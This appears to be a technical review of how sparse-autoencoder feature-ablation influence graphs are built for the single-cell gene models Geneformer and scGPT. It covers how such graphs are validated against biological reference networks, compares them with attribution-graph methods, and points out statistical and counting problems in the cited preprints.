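# Validating feature-ablation influence graphs from sparse autoencoders against external reference networks

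## Background: features, ablation and reference networks

A feature-ablation influence graph maps cause and effect inside a neural network. Its nodes are features, which are recurring patterns in the network's internal activity that researchers extract with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each edge is an arrow from one feature to a later feature whose activity changes when a researcher switches the first one off.

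These graphs can be too large to check by hand. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, found 96,892 edges across four experiments on Geneformer and scGPT, two transformer models that learn from the gene activity of single cells. One shortcut is to compare the graph with a reference network, a catalogue of relations (such as which gene regulates which) that other people compiled without looking at the model. Much of the direct evidence on such comparisons comes from this one author's preprints, so it is important to know exactly what the graph and the catalogue contain.

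### The residual stream and the trouble with neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits its input into tokens and keeps one vector of numbers for each. Every layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it a shared communication channel because whatever an early layer adds is available to every later layer.

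Examining a vector's coordinates, or single neurons, one at a time mostly fails to show what the vector contains. Zhao gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network holds more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few features are active at once, but it means that any single neuron responds to a mixture of features.

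### What a sparse autoencoder does

An autoencoder is a network whose training goal is to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder has to do so with only a handful of active units out of a very large set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the version that Kendiukhov later applied to gene models. Write x for a residual-stream vector, E for the encoder matrix, D for the decoder matrix and b for a learned offset:

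z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder gives every feature a score on this input. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the resulting entries of z are the features' activations. Each column of D is one feature's direction in the residual stream, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The decoder adds up the k chosen directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂.

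A toy case makes this concrete. Take vectors of three numbers, no offset, k = 2, and a dictionary of four features:

- feature 1: (1, 0, 0)
- feature 2: (0, 1, 0)
- feature 3: (0, 0, 1)
- feature 4: (0.6, −0.8, 0)

Let the encoder score each feature by its dot product with x, and let x = (3.4, −3.7, 4). The scores for features 1 to 4 are 3.4, −3.7, 4 and 5. TopK keeps the two largest, which are 5 for feature 4 and 4 for feature 3. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, −4, 4). Subtracting this from x leaves an error of (0.4, 0.3, 0).

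Feature 1 scored 3.4, but its activation is zero because two other features scored higher. If feature 3's score dropped below 3.4, feature 1 would switch on even though its own score had not changed. An activation can therefore change through the selection rule alone, which matters when changes in activation are used as evidence for an edge.

Gao and colleagues chose TopK over an older method that penalizes the total size of the activations. The penalty needs tuning and shrinks every activation towards zero. A newer variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest scores across a batch of inputs, so some inputs get more active features than others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK in training and replaces it with a fixed threshold when the SAE is in use.

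The decoder misses much more in practice than in the toy case. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained one SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers, with 4,608 features for vectors of 1,152 numbers and k = 32. These SAEs explain 77% to 85% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. For scGPT, whose SAEs have 2,048 features for vectors of 512 numbers, the range is 86% to 94%. Large language models have this gap too. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A graph whose nodes are all features leaves out whatever the model does with the part of the activations that the SAE misses.

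The dictionary is also not unique. Zhao points out that if two real features always occur together in the training data, no method that only tries to reconstruct the data can reliably separate them. Genes that rise and fall together are common, so this is a real concern for the gene models, and Zhao's advice to treat an SAE as a proposal about features seems right.

### How features get their labels

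A feature is at first only a direction with a number attached, and it is interpreted afterwards from the inputs on which it is most active. In language models, a person or another model looks through those inputs and writes a description. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) also considered features' causal effects, and their crowdworkers rated SAE features in a small language model as significantly more interpretable than its neurons.

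Features in gene models can be labelled more mechanically. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and compared them with the gene sets in five biological databases. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an overlap at least that large occurring by chance, and a correction accounts for the many comparisons. If the overlap is significant, the database term becomes a label for the feature. For example, one feature in Geneformer's first layer activates most strongly on RRM1, E2F1, MCM4, MCM6 and RAD51, and its labels relate to DNA replication and repair. At least one label was assigned to 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's.

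Most labelled features have several terms. The Geneformer results contain 336,067 feature-term pairs for 43,241 labelled features, nearly eight each on average, so someone has to choose which term appears in the diagram. That choice can change how an edge is interpreted. In the feature atlas, first-layer feature F3717, whose top genes are CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, represents the cell cycle. In the circuit-tracing preprint, Kendiukhov labels first-layer feature F3717 "DNA Repair" and interprets its strong edge to a kinetochore feature (the kinetochore attaches chromosomes to the machinery that separates them) as the known route from DNA damage to the checkpoint that halts division. The two preprints appear to use the same dictionary, since F2829 represents MAPK signalling in both. If so, the atlas label supports a much less interesting interpretation of the same edge, in which one feature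 for dividing cells affects another.

### From one ablation to a graph

Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero, or to another fixed value, and running the rest of the model. In the toy case, ablating feature 4 removes 5 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) from the stream and turns (3.4, −3.7, 4) into (0.4, 0.3, 4). The later layers compute from the altered vector, and SAEs at those layers show which of their features have changed. Kendiukhov draws an edge from the ablated feature to a later one if the later feature's change is consistent enough across cells and its standardised effect (the mean change divided by a standard deviation) exceeds 0.5 in absolute value.

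Three features from Geneformer are enough to show the form of the result:

| Ablated feature | Later feature | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| DNA damage response, layer 0 | DNA damage response, layer 5 | −3.84 |
| DNA damage response, layer 5 | G2/M transition, layer 17 | −2.66 |
| DNA damage response, layer 0 | G2/M transition, layer 17 | −2.30 |

G2/M is the point at which a cell enters division. The minus signs mean the later feature became less active when the earlier one was ablated, so the earlier feature had been supporting it. Kendiukhov reads the bottom row as a shortcut past layer 5. This doesn't follow from the number alone, because ablating the layer-0 feature also weakens the layer-5 feature, and some or all of the effect at layer 17 may have passed through layer 5.

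The picture resembles textbook biology, in which DNA damage triggers a checkpoint that stops the cell from dividing, but this resemblance may not be evidence about Geneformer.

### Models whose tokens are genes

Geneformer and scGPT are single-cell foundation models, which are transformers trained on the gene expression of individual cells, with genes in place of words. The expression data are counts of each gene's RNA copies in each cell.

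Geneformer takes a ranked list of a cell's genes as input. Its developers explain in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) that the software divides each gene's expression by that gene's typical level across the training collection, then sorts the genes. A gene that is highly expressed in every cell therefore ranks lower, while a transcription factor (a protein that turns other genes up or down) can rank at the top in the few cells where it is unusually active. Training hides 15% of the genes in a cell, and the model uses the visible genes to predict each hidden one from a vocabulary of 20,271. scGPT takes expression values as well as gene names, and also trains by predicting masked genes.

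Kendiukhov's comparison table lists Geneformer as trained on about 30 million cells with a next-token objective. Its developers, Chen and colleagues, instead report about 104 million cells for the current family of models, including the 316-million-parameter version that Kendiukhov studied, and masked training throughout. *scPRINT*, the paper on a competing model, gives the same description of Geneformer as the developers. The discrepancy does not affect the SAE measurements, but it matters for any explanation of them based on how the model learned.

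Chen and colleagues excluded malignant cells and immortalised cell lines from Geneformer's training data because heavy mutation can change what a gene does. Kendiukhov's largest Geneformer experiment uses K562 cells, an immortalised leukaemia line, so the biggest influence graph for this model describes its behaviour on a type of cell excluded from its training. A smaller graph uses cells from Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of healthy human tissue.

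These models are useful here because biologists already know a lot about genes, from both curated networks and experiments that intervene on real cells. Kendiukhov uses a genome-scale screen with CRISPRi, a technique for turning down a chosen gene; the K562 data cover 643,413 cells and 2,023 targeted genes. A researcher can switch off a feature in the model, turn down the corresponding gene in a cell, and see whether the same things change. Language has no close equivalent to this experiment. A dictionary may list a spaniel as a kind of dog, but researchers can't test that relationship by removing one and measuring the effect on the other.

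### What the reference networks record

TRRUST is the closest in form to an influence graph because it lists directed relations from a transcription factor to a target gene. Han, Shim and colleagues (2015) built it by text-mining about 20 million abstracts and checking the candidate sentences by hand (*TRRUST*). The original release had 8,015 relations. The current version has 8,444 human relations for 800 factors, according to *Mechanisms of cellular senescence combined with molecular docking strategies*, a biomarker study that draws on it. That averages a little over ten targets per factor, a fraction of the true number. Relations are also signed. *A Static Magnetic Field Inhibits the Migration and Telomerase Function*, which used the same version for mouse genes, sorted targets into activation, repression and unknown.

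STRING is far larger and uses a far looser definition of a link. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Human Liver Regeneration* reports that version 12 covers 59.3 million proteins from 12,535 organisms. Its basic relation is the functional association, which *The STRING database in 2025* (Szklarczyk, Nastou and colleagues, 2024) defines as two different proteins contributing to a common function. The proteins may bind to, regulate or even work against each other. Every association has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which combines seven kinds of evidence: three from comparing genomes, and one each from co-expression, laboratory assays, curated databases and text mining.

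Two genes are co-expressed when they tend to be active in the same conditions. Geneformer and scGPT learn from co-expression, and Szklarczyk and colleagues are adding more co-expression data, from public single-cell datasets, to version 12.5 of STRING. When a model's features agree with STRING, both may therefore just reflect the same regularity in the same sort of data. Version 12.5 also introduces a directed regulatory network, based partly on regulatory statements that a language model extracts from the literature with 75% precision on test documents.

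Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome record which genes belong to each term or pathway. Gene Ontology assigns genes to terms for biological processes, molecular functions and parts of the cell. KEGG provides pathway maps, and Reactome arranges its pathways in nested groups. A pathway map may contain arrows, but the usual comparison ignores them and checks only whether two genes, or two features, share a term. A shared term can make an edge look plausible but doesn't indicate its direction. STRING imports associations from all three databases and calibrates its scores on KEGG's pathways, so matches to STRING and KEGG are not independent evidence for a feature pair.

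For language models, the candidate reference networks are lexical and factual. WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the sets, chiefly by "is a kind of" and "is a part of". ConceptNet collects everyday associations, such as that a knife is used for cutting. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, holds statements about particular things, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Most of these links have a direction, but it describes how meanings are related. We cannot infer from "a spaniel is a kind of dog" whether a spaniel feature in a transformer should act on a dog feature, the reverse, or neither.

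These catalogues describe genes, proteins, words and places, not neural networks. A model trained on data about those things will learn many of the same regularities, however it works internally. It is therefore unclear what we learn about the model when its influence graph matches a catalogue more often than expected by chance.

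## How single-feature ablation produces an influence graph

Kendiukhov's March 2026 circuit-tracing preprint describes a fixed ablation procedure for Geneformer and scGPT. For one source feature (the feature to be ablated) and one cell at a time, the procedure compares a normal run of the model with an ablated one.

### One ablation, step by step

1. Run the model normally on the cell and save the residual stream at every layer. Call the saved state at the source layer h.
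2. Encode h with that layer's SAE to get the activations z. Make a copy, z′, in which the activation of the source feature f is zero.
3. Decode both versions and add the difference to the original state: h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z).
4. Run the remaining layers from h′ and save the altered state at each of them.
5. At every later layer, encode the normal state and the altered state with that layer's SAE. The change in later feature j is Δⱼ = Enc(altered)ⱼ − Enc(normal)ⱼ.

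The two decodings in step 3 differ only in what feature f contributes, so the step amounts to subtracting f's activation times f's direction from h. Replacing h with Dec(z′) would be simpler, but would also discard everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the background section's toy case, x = (3.4, −3.7, 4) and the decoder returns (3, −4, 4). Subtracting feature 4's contribution from x gives (0.4, 0.3, 4). Replacing x with the decoding gives (0, 0, 4), so the loss of (0.4, 0.3, 0) would affect the later layers along with the ablation. Geneformer's SAEs miss 15% to 23% of the variance, so this unwanted effect could easily be larger than the effect of a single feature.

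Kendiukhov holds nothing fixed after the source layer. Every feature between the source and the target can change, and so can attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Δⱼ is therefore the total influence along all routes from f to j.

Most of these changes are exactly zero at any given token because the SAE keeps only 32 of Geneformer's 4,608 features, so a typical later feature is off both before and after the ablation. A cell contains many gene tokens, but the formulas have no token index and don't specify how to combine the changes at different tokens into one number for the cell.

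### From changes to an edge

The next task is to summarize the changes over all the cells. Write Δ̄ for the mean change in a later feature and s for the standard deviation:

d = Δ̄ / s

consistency = the share of cells in which the change has the same sign as Δ̄

Kendiukhov draws an edge if |d| is above 0.5 and the consistency is above 0.7. The 0.5 threshold follows Jacob Cohen's convention for a medium-sized effect. Kendiukhov concedes that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that other values would give different edge counts.

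Here is one edge worked through with invented numbers for five cells:

| Cell | Target's activation, normal run | Target's activation, source ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 |

The five changes add up to −2.0, so the mean is −0.4. Their standard deviation is 0.37, which makes d = −0.4 / 0.37, or about −1.07. Four of the five changes are negative, like the mean, so the consistency is 0.8. Both d and the consistency pass their thresholds, so the graph gains an arrow from the source to this target with the value −1.07.

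### What the sign means

Kendiukhov calls an edge "inhibitory" when d is negative and "excitatory" when d is positive. These names describe what ablating the source does to the target, so they are the reverse of ordinary usage. The source of an "inhibitory" edge normally promotes its target, and the source of an "excitatory" edge normally suppresses it.

By this convention, 80.1% of the edges in Geneformer's K562 graph are inhibitory, as are 65.5% in scGPT's and 89.4% when Geneformer processes cells from healthy tissue. Kendiukhov correctly interprets this to mean that most source features supply something that later features depend on, although the word "inhibitory" suggests that features suppress each other.

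The names can cause errors when someone compares the graph with a signed reference network. In TRRUST, "repression" means that a transcription factor lowers its target, so it corresponds to the edges that Kendiukhov calls excitatory. Comparing the graph with a CRISPRi experiment doesn't require swapping the signs, because turning down a gene and ablating a feature are both removals, so a drop in the target has the same sign in both.

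Some positive edges may also come from the SAE's selection rule. As in the toy case, a later feature can switch on just because the ablation pushed another one out of the top 32. Kendiukhov takes scGPT's larger share of positive edges as a sign that features compete inside the model. That may be right, but the SAE also makes features compete, because it always keeps the same number of them, and d doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of competition.

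### A tiny effect can have a large d

Whether d measures the strength of an influence depends on the standard deviation s in its denominator. Kendiukhov describes s as a "pooled standard deviation", which would usually mean the spread of the target's activation from cell to cell, averaged over the normal and ablated runs. But the procedure keeps a running mean and variance only for the changes in activation, so it can compute only the spread of those changes.

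Another target might also have an activation of around 2, but change by −0.0011, −0.0010, −0.0009, −0.0010 and −0.0010 in the five cells. The ablation has lowered its activation by about 0.05%. The mean change is −0.001 and the standard deviation of the changes is about 0.00007, so d is roughly −14. By this measure, the edge is 13 times stronger than the one in the table, even though the target in the table lost a fifth of its activation.

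Dividing by the spread of the activations gives a more sensible order. The target in the table has a spread of about 0.68, so its d becomes −0.59 and the edge stays in the graph. If the other target varies about as much between cells, its d becomes roughly −0.001 and there is no edge.

A large d in Kendiukhov's graphs therefore means that the target responds in much the same way in every cell. The largest in magnitude is −8.19, for the edge from a protein-breakdown feature in scGPT's layer 0 to a chromatin feature in layer 1. That effect could be large, or it could be small but very consistent. Reporting the mean change as a fraction of the target's normal activation, alongside d, would show which.

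Small but consistent effects are also to be expected from this kind of intervention. The network is deterministic, and subtracting a vector from the residual stream slightly changes nearly every later calculation. If these changes are similar in each cell, many targets can pass both thresholds even when the source has no particular role in producing them.

### Counting the edges

Kendiukhov first applied the procedure to the 30 features at each source layer with the most, and most significant, matches to biological databases. For Geneformer, this gave 120 source features, which Kendiukhov ablated in 200 K562 cells. In a follow-up paper, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated every active feature at one layer.

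| | Selective run | Exhaustive run |
|---|---|---|
| Source features | 120 at four layers | 4,065 at layer 5 |
| Cells | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | up to 17 | 3 (layers 6, 11 and 17) |
| Reported edges | 52,116 | 1,393,850 |
| Computing time | 7.5 hours | 17.7 hours |

A feature counts as "active" if it is on for at least one in a thousand tokens, which excludes 543 of the 4,608 features. The exhaustive run was feasible on a single Apple laptop because Kendiukhov computed the normal passes once and reused them for every feature. Without this reuse, the run was estimated to take about 20 days.

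The selective run's total of 52,116 doesn't match the same preprint's table of edges by source layer, which adds up to 164,872. For scGPT, the reported total is 31,380, but the rows for the three source layers (49,777, 41,409 and 11,361) add up to 102,547. In both models the reported total is a little under a third of the sum.

The larger number is more likely to be correct, because the seven scGPT hubs (features with unusually many outgoing edges) listed in the preprint have 30,777 outgoing edges between them. If the total were only 31,380, the other 83 source features would share just 603.

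The edge totals may be too low because they merge targets that have the same feature number in different layers. Kendiukhov counts 1,960 unique target features in scGPT, yet the largest hub alone has 6,494 targets. Both can be true only if the count of 1,960 ignores the layer, so that feature 100 at layer 5 and feature 100 at layer 6 count as one target. These two features come from separately trained SAEs and have only their number in common. This explanation for the low totals is a guess, but if it is right, any percentage computed from the merged graph, including the share of edges whose two ends have related labels, could mix up unrelated features.

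In the follow-up, Kendiukhov makes another error by describing the exhaustive graph as a 27-fold expansion, which assumes that the earlier 52,116 edges came from 30 features when they came from 120. The number of forward passes confirms this. Ablating 120 features in 200 cells takes 24,000 passes, and 200 normal passes for each of four source layers bring the total to 24,800, close to the 24,776 reported for the selective run. Thirty features would have needed about 6,200.

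The expansion is about 8.5-fold from a baseline of 164,872 edges. Even this ratio is weak evidence about the model, because the exhaustive run had 34 times as many source features, a tenth of the cells and far fewer target layers.

Edges per source feature and target layer give a fairer comparison of the two runs. In the exhaustive run, the average source feature has 171 edges to layer 6, 109 to layer 11 and 63 to layer 17. In the selective run, the average falls from 191 to 62 across the later layers. So features chosen for their rich biological labels have about as many edges as features in general, and in both runs an ablation affects fewer features in more distant layers.

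The edges are unevenly distributed. The median layer-5 feature has 284, while 72 features have more than 1,000 and the largest hub has 2,138. The hubs have biological labels about as often as other features do. Kendiukhov reports that 8 of the top 20 hubs have no label, but so do 46.2% of all 4,065 features, or about nine in every 20. These figures don't support the preprint's conclusion that unannotated hubs dominate the graph. They do show that selecting features by their labels leaves out a good part of the graph, including some of its most connected nodes.

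### How many of the edges could be chance?

The exhaustive run used only 20 cells per feature, and Kendiukhov mentions that this reduces the power to detect small effects. Using so few cells can also let more pairs pass the threshold by chance.

The standardised effect d converts to a t statistic through t = d × √n, where n is the number of cells. With 200 cells, |d| = 0.5 gives a t of about 7 in magnitude, which chance would almost never produce. With 20 cells, it gives about 2.24. If changes varied randomly around zero, a value at least that large in either direction would occur a little under 4% of the time.

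Each of the 4,065 source features has 3 × 4,608 = 13,824 possible targets, so the run tested about 56.2 million pairs. If just under 4% of these pairs became edges by chance, there would be about 2.1 million edges, which is more than the 1.39 million (2.5% of the pairs) that the run found.

The consistency rule lowers the chance figure, because some pairs that pass on d will not have the same sign in at least 15 of the 20 cells. But the calculation is rough mainly because it assumes that the change in every pair varies from cell to cell, when a great many changes are exactly zero. Some target features are almost never active, and others are active but never on the tokens that the ablation reaches. A change of zero has no sign, so a pair with zero change in six or more cells cannot get an edge. The proportion of pairs with enough non-zero changes to qualify is unknown, but if it were a quarter,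 chance would account for at most about 0.9% of all pairs, far below the observed 2.5%.

The edge density in the selective run is some reason to think that most edges in the exhaustive run are real. The selective run used 200 cells, so chance had almost no effect on its edges, yet it found a similar number per feature and layer. If most of the exhaustive run's edges were accidental, we would expect the selective run to have found far fewer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the selective run used different features and mostly different layers.

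A sign-flip test would show how many edges would appear if the direction of the changes were random. For each source feature, the test multiplies all the changes in a randomly chosen half of the cells by −1, applies the same two thresholds and counts the edges. Zeros stay zero when their sign is flipped, so the test allows for them. It needs the changes in each cell, but Kendiukhov's code stores only running totals, so someone would have to repeat the ablations, which would take 17.7 hours on a laptop. Repeating them on 20 different cells would also help, because an edge that arose by chance should rarely reappear with the same sign.

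Neither check would show whether an edge depends on the particular feature. To test that, the researcher could subtract a random vector of the same magnitude at the same tokens and count the edges that appear. If the count is similar to the one from ablating the feature, the graph mostly reflects how Geneformer responds to perturbation in general.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Ablation is slow because each source feature needs its own pass through the model for every cell. The exhaustive run took about 81,300 passes for a single layer. In 2024 Marks and colleagues avoided most of this computation for language models by estimating the effects from gradients, which are the rates at which one quantity in the network changes when another changes slightly.

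Their method starts from a behaviour. The researcher chooses a number m that summarizes the model's output. For subject-verb agreement this could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", after "The teacher" in one input and "The teachers" in the other. The effect of a feature on m is

effect = m (with the feature's activation changed from a to a′) − m (unchanged)

where a′ is the feature's activation on the other input, or zero if there is no other input. The cheap estimate, known as attribution patching, is

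estimate = (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a′ − a)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. The estimate assumes that m changes linearly between a and a′, so it can be badly off when m is nonlinear in that range. For example, suppose m is 0 until a reaches 3, then increases by 1 for each unit of a. If the feature's activation is 4, ablating it to 0 lowers m from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. The gradient at 4 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × (0 − 4) = −4.

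Marks and colleagues reduce this error with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at ten points between a′ and a. In the example, the points are 0, 0.4, 0.8, …, 3.6. The gradient is 1 at the last two and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.8, closer to the true −1. In Pythia-70M, their 70-million-parameter model, simple attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated the effects in the earliest layers, so they used the ten-point version. The extra computation grows with both the number of points and the number of successive steps in the network, because a feature and the later features that depend on it need separate calculations. This was practical because the model was small.

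After discarding features with little effect on m, they estimate the edges between those that remain. An edge's value is the effect of the earlier feature on m that passes through the later one. For neighbouring points in the residual stream, they subtract the effect that travels through the attention and MLP blocks in between (MLP blocks process each token separately), because other edges already account for it. They also include the SAE's reconstruction error as a node, which shows how much of the behaviour passes through the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't explain. Kendiukhov leaves this error in the residual stream but gives it no node.

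This graph includes a feature only if it matters for the chosen output, whereas Kendiukhov's includes every later feature that changes reliably, whether or not the model's prediction depends on it.

Gradients take little compute when there is only one target, because one backward pass estimates the effect of all earlier features on it. Estimating effects on all 13,824 targets of the exhaustive run would take a backward pass for each target, whereas ablating a feature measures its effect on all of them in one forward pass. Gradients also miss a target that is off in the normal run but would turn on after the ablation, because its activation has zero gradient while it is off.

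*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a post on extending the method to a larger model, points out that the method requires three SAEs at every layer, which together usually have more parameters than the model. Kendiukhov's approach needs only one SAE per layer. The post also argues that scoring features one at a time misses their collective effects, a criticism that applies equally to single-feature ablation.

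### Attribution graphs

More recent work on language models replaces part of the model before tracing it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic developed for its own models. The method uses transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs its input vector, while a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, again through a small number of active features, so its features can stand in for the block's calculation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

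The researchers then study one prompt at a time. They fix two things at the values they had on this prompt: the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the scaling factors in the normalization steps. They add the transcoder's errors back as separate nodes, so that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. What remains between one feature and the next is linear, and an edge has a simple definition:

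edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight sums all the linear paths from s to t that run through the residual stream and the fixed attention without passing through another feature. The edges into a feature add up to its score before the activation threshold. For example, a source with activation 2 and weight 0.6 contributes 1.2, and a source with activation 3 and weight −0.2 contributes −0.6. If an error node contributes 0.3, the target's score is 0.9.

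These edges differ from Kendiukhov's in three ways. A positive value means the source supports the target, so the signs are opposite to those of d. An edge's size is in the units of the target's score, so a weak influence has a small value even if it is consistent. Each edge covers only the source's direct contribution, and influence through other features appears as a chain of edges.

The attribution graph takes where the model attends as given, so it omits any influence on that choice. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. Kendiukhov's procedure would pick up such an effect, because attention can change after the ablation. In the later *Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with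 the Language of Features*, Olah, one of Ameisen's co-authors, separates what an attention head reads and writes from where it attends, and describes both in terms of features. The attribution graph captures only the reading and writing.

Training the transcoder takes most of the compute. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest one replaced the 18-layer model's MLP blocks without error correction, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. Analysing each new prompt with a trained transcoder takes comparatively little compute. A short prompt can still produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph according to influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the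 explained behaviour.

Even when the substitute's output exactly matches the original model's on one prompt, it may not compute that output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore push the original model's activations along a feature's direction and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They found general agreement across prompts, with some deviations. Kendiukhov uses much the same kind of intervention to measure the edges in the first place. The advantage of ablation is that these measurements come from the original model, and the SAE is used only to choose which vector to subtract and to describe the result.

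Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* has since applied the method to a case where the right answer was already known. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) built ProtoMech, a substitute of this kind for the protein model ESM2, and report that it reveals known biological motifs. With a similar substitute for Geneformer, researchers could compare an attribution graph with Kendiukhov's ablation graph on the same cells and see which of the 1.39 million ablation edges are direct.

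## What an edge in the graph does and does not establish

An edge from feature A to feature C represents A's total effect on C, including any effect that passes through other features. Claims about how a model's features are connected usually require evidence of the direct effect, which excludes those indirect routes.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose features A, B and C form a chain in which B = 0.5 × A and C = 2 × B. If A is 4, then B is 2 and C is 4. Ablating A sets B, and therefore C, to 0, so the graph gains an edge from A to C even though C is computed directly from B alone.

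To find the direct effect, the researcher ablates A while holding B at its normal value of 2. C stays at 4, so the direct effect is zero. If the rule were C = 2B + 0.25A instead, C would start at 5 and ablating A would lower it by 5. With B held fixed, C would fall by only 1, which is the direct effect. The other 4 goes through B.

A's direct effect on C and its effect through B can also cancel. If C = 2B − A, then C is 0 both before and after the ablation. A missing edge therefore doesn't show that two features are unconnected.

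Kendiukhov's "skip connection" from the layer-0 DNA damage feature to the layer-17 cell-division feature needs this kind of test. The layer-0 ablation would be repeated with the layer-5 DNA damage feature held at its normal value, to measure how much of the effect at layer 17 remains. Multiplying the d values along the chain would not measure this, because each has its own denominator. If the effect persisted, the test would rule out only that layer-5 feature as the route. The effect could still pass through any of the other 4,607 features at that layer, or through the part of the residual stream that the SAE does not reconstruct.

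### Some edges may be copies

The residual stream carries a vector forward unless later layers change it. If a researcher removes a vector at layer 0, it will also be missing at layer 5, and any layer-5 feature with a similar direction will weaken. The graph then gains an edge because two SAEs detected the same vector at different layers, even though the layers in between computed nothing from it.

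Directions do persist across layers in language models. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared SAE features at neighbouring layers. After the first few layers of GPT-2 Small, 60% to 70% of features had a match in the next layer. In the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, over 95% did. A match required a cosine similarity of only 0.3, where 1 means the same direction, but this is still about three times the average for random pairs.

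Several of Kendiukhov's prominent edges could be copies. The edge with d = −3.84 joins two features both labeled "DNA damage response". In scGPT, a layer-0 proteasome feature affects proteasome features at nearly every later layer, and these edges make up 16 of the 50 strongest circuits. Kendiukhov suggests that the model tracks protein breakdown throughout its computation, but a vector that stays in the residual stream would produce the same edges.

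We can test for copying with little compute by subtracting the source feature's vector directly from the normal state at the later layer and encoding the result without running any layers. If the target changes about as much as it did in the real ablation, copying is enough to explain the edge. This test matters for comparisons with reference networks because two copies of one feature will usually share a label.

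### Dependence, role and mechanism

The weakest claim an edge can support is that the target depends on the source, meaning that the target changes in these cells when the source is removed. A stronger claim is that the source has a particular role, for example that it carries information about DNA damage to later layers. A still stronger claim, about mechanism, is that the pair forms a step in how the model reaches its prediction.

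A label based on a feature's activations can misdescribe its effect on the model's output. Kendiukhov took 14 Geneformer features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones and amplified them in immature cells. If the model used these features as evidence of maturity, its output should have moved towards the mature pattern. On average, the output moved towards that pattern for five features, including all three at layer 17, and away from it for the other nine. The shifts were tiny, at most 0.003 in a difference of cosine similarities, but their direction would have been hard to predict from the activations.

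In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied the same problem in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is the name that appears once. An SAE at layer 9 had features that were active mainly when a particular name was the answer. Among the ten most selective features, ablating the more selective ones tended to have a smaller effect (a correlation of −0.56). With only ten features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the inverse relationship is doubtful. Still, the result does not support the assumption that the most selective features have the largest effects when ablated.

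The number of edges can also mislead. Early-layer features have the most targets because more layers come after them. Kendiukhov describes early-layer hubs in Geneformer as "broadcast nodes", the largest being a Golgi feature at layer 0 with 8,028 targets. Those targets are spread over 17 later layers, or about 472 per layer. The best-connected feature at layer 15 has 3,257 targets in just two layers, or about 1,630 per layer. On average, layer-0 sources have 145 targets per layer, compared with 307 for layer-15 sources.

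An ablation can only affect later layers, so every edge in the graph runs from an earlier layer to a later one, whatever the biological order. Kendiukhov counts 300 edges from DNA damage features to cell-cycle features and treats their forward direction as confirmation that Geneformer's layers follow the biological order, in which DNA damage comes before the halt to cell division. It would be useful to compare this count with the number of edges from cell-cycle features to DNA damage features, adjusted for how many features of each kind Kendiukhov ablated at each layer.

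Kendiukhov also uses co-activation to validate the edges. Between 91% and 95% of the features that an ablation affects are also targets in a separate graph of features that tend to be active together. However, nearly every feature is a target in the co-activation graph:

| Layers | Share of all features that are co-activation targets | Share of ablation targets that are co-activation targets |
|---|---|---|
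| 0 to 5 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

The first column, the number of co-activation targets divided by 4,608, is the overlap we would expect if the ablation targets were chosen at random. The observed overlap is nearly the same, so it provides almost no support for the edges.

### Redundancy and repair

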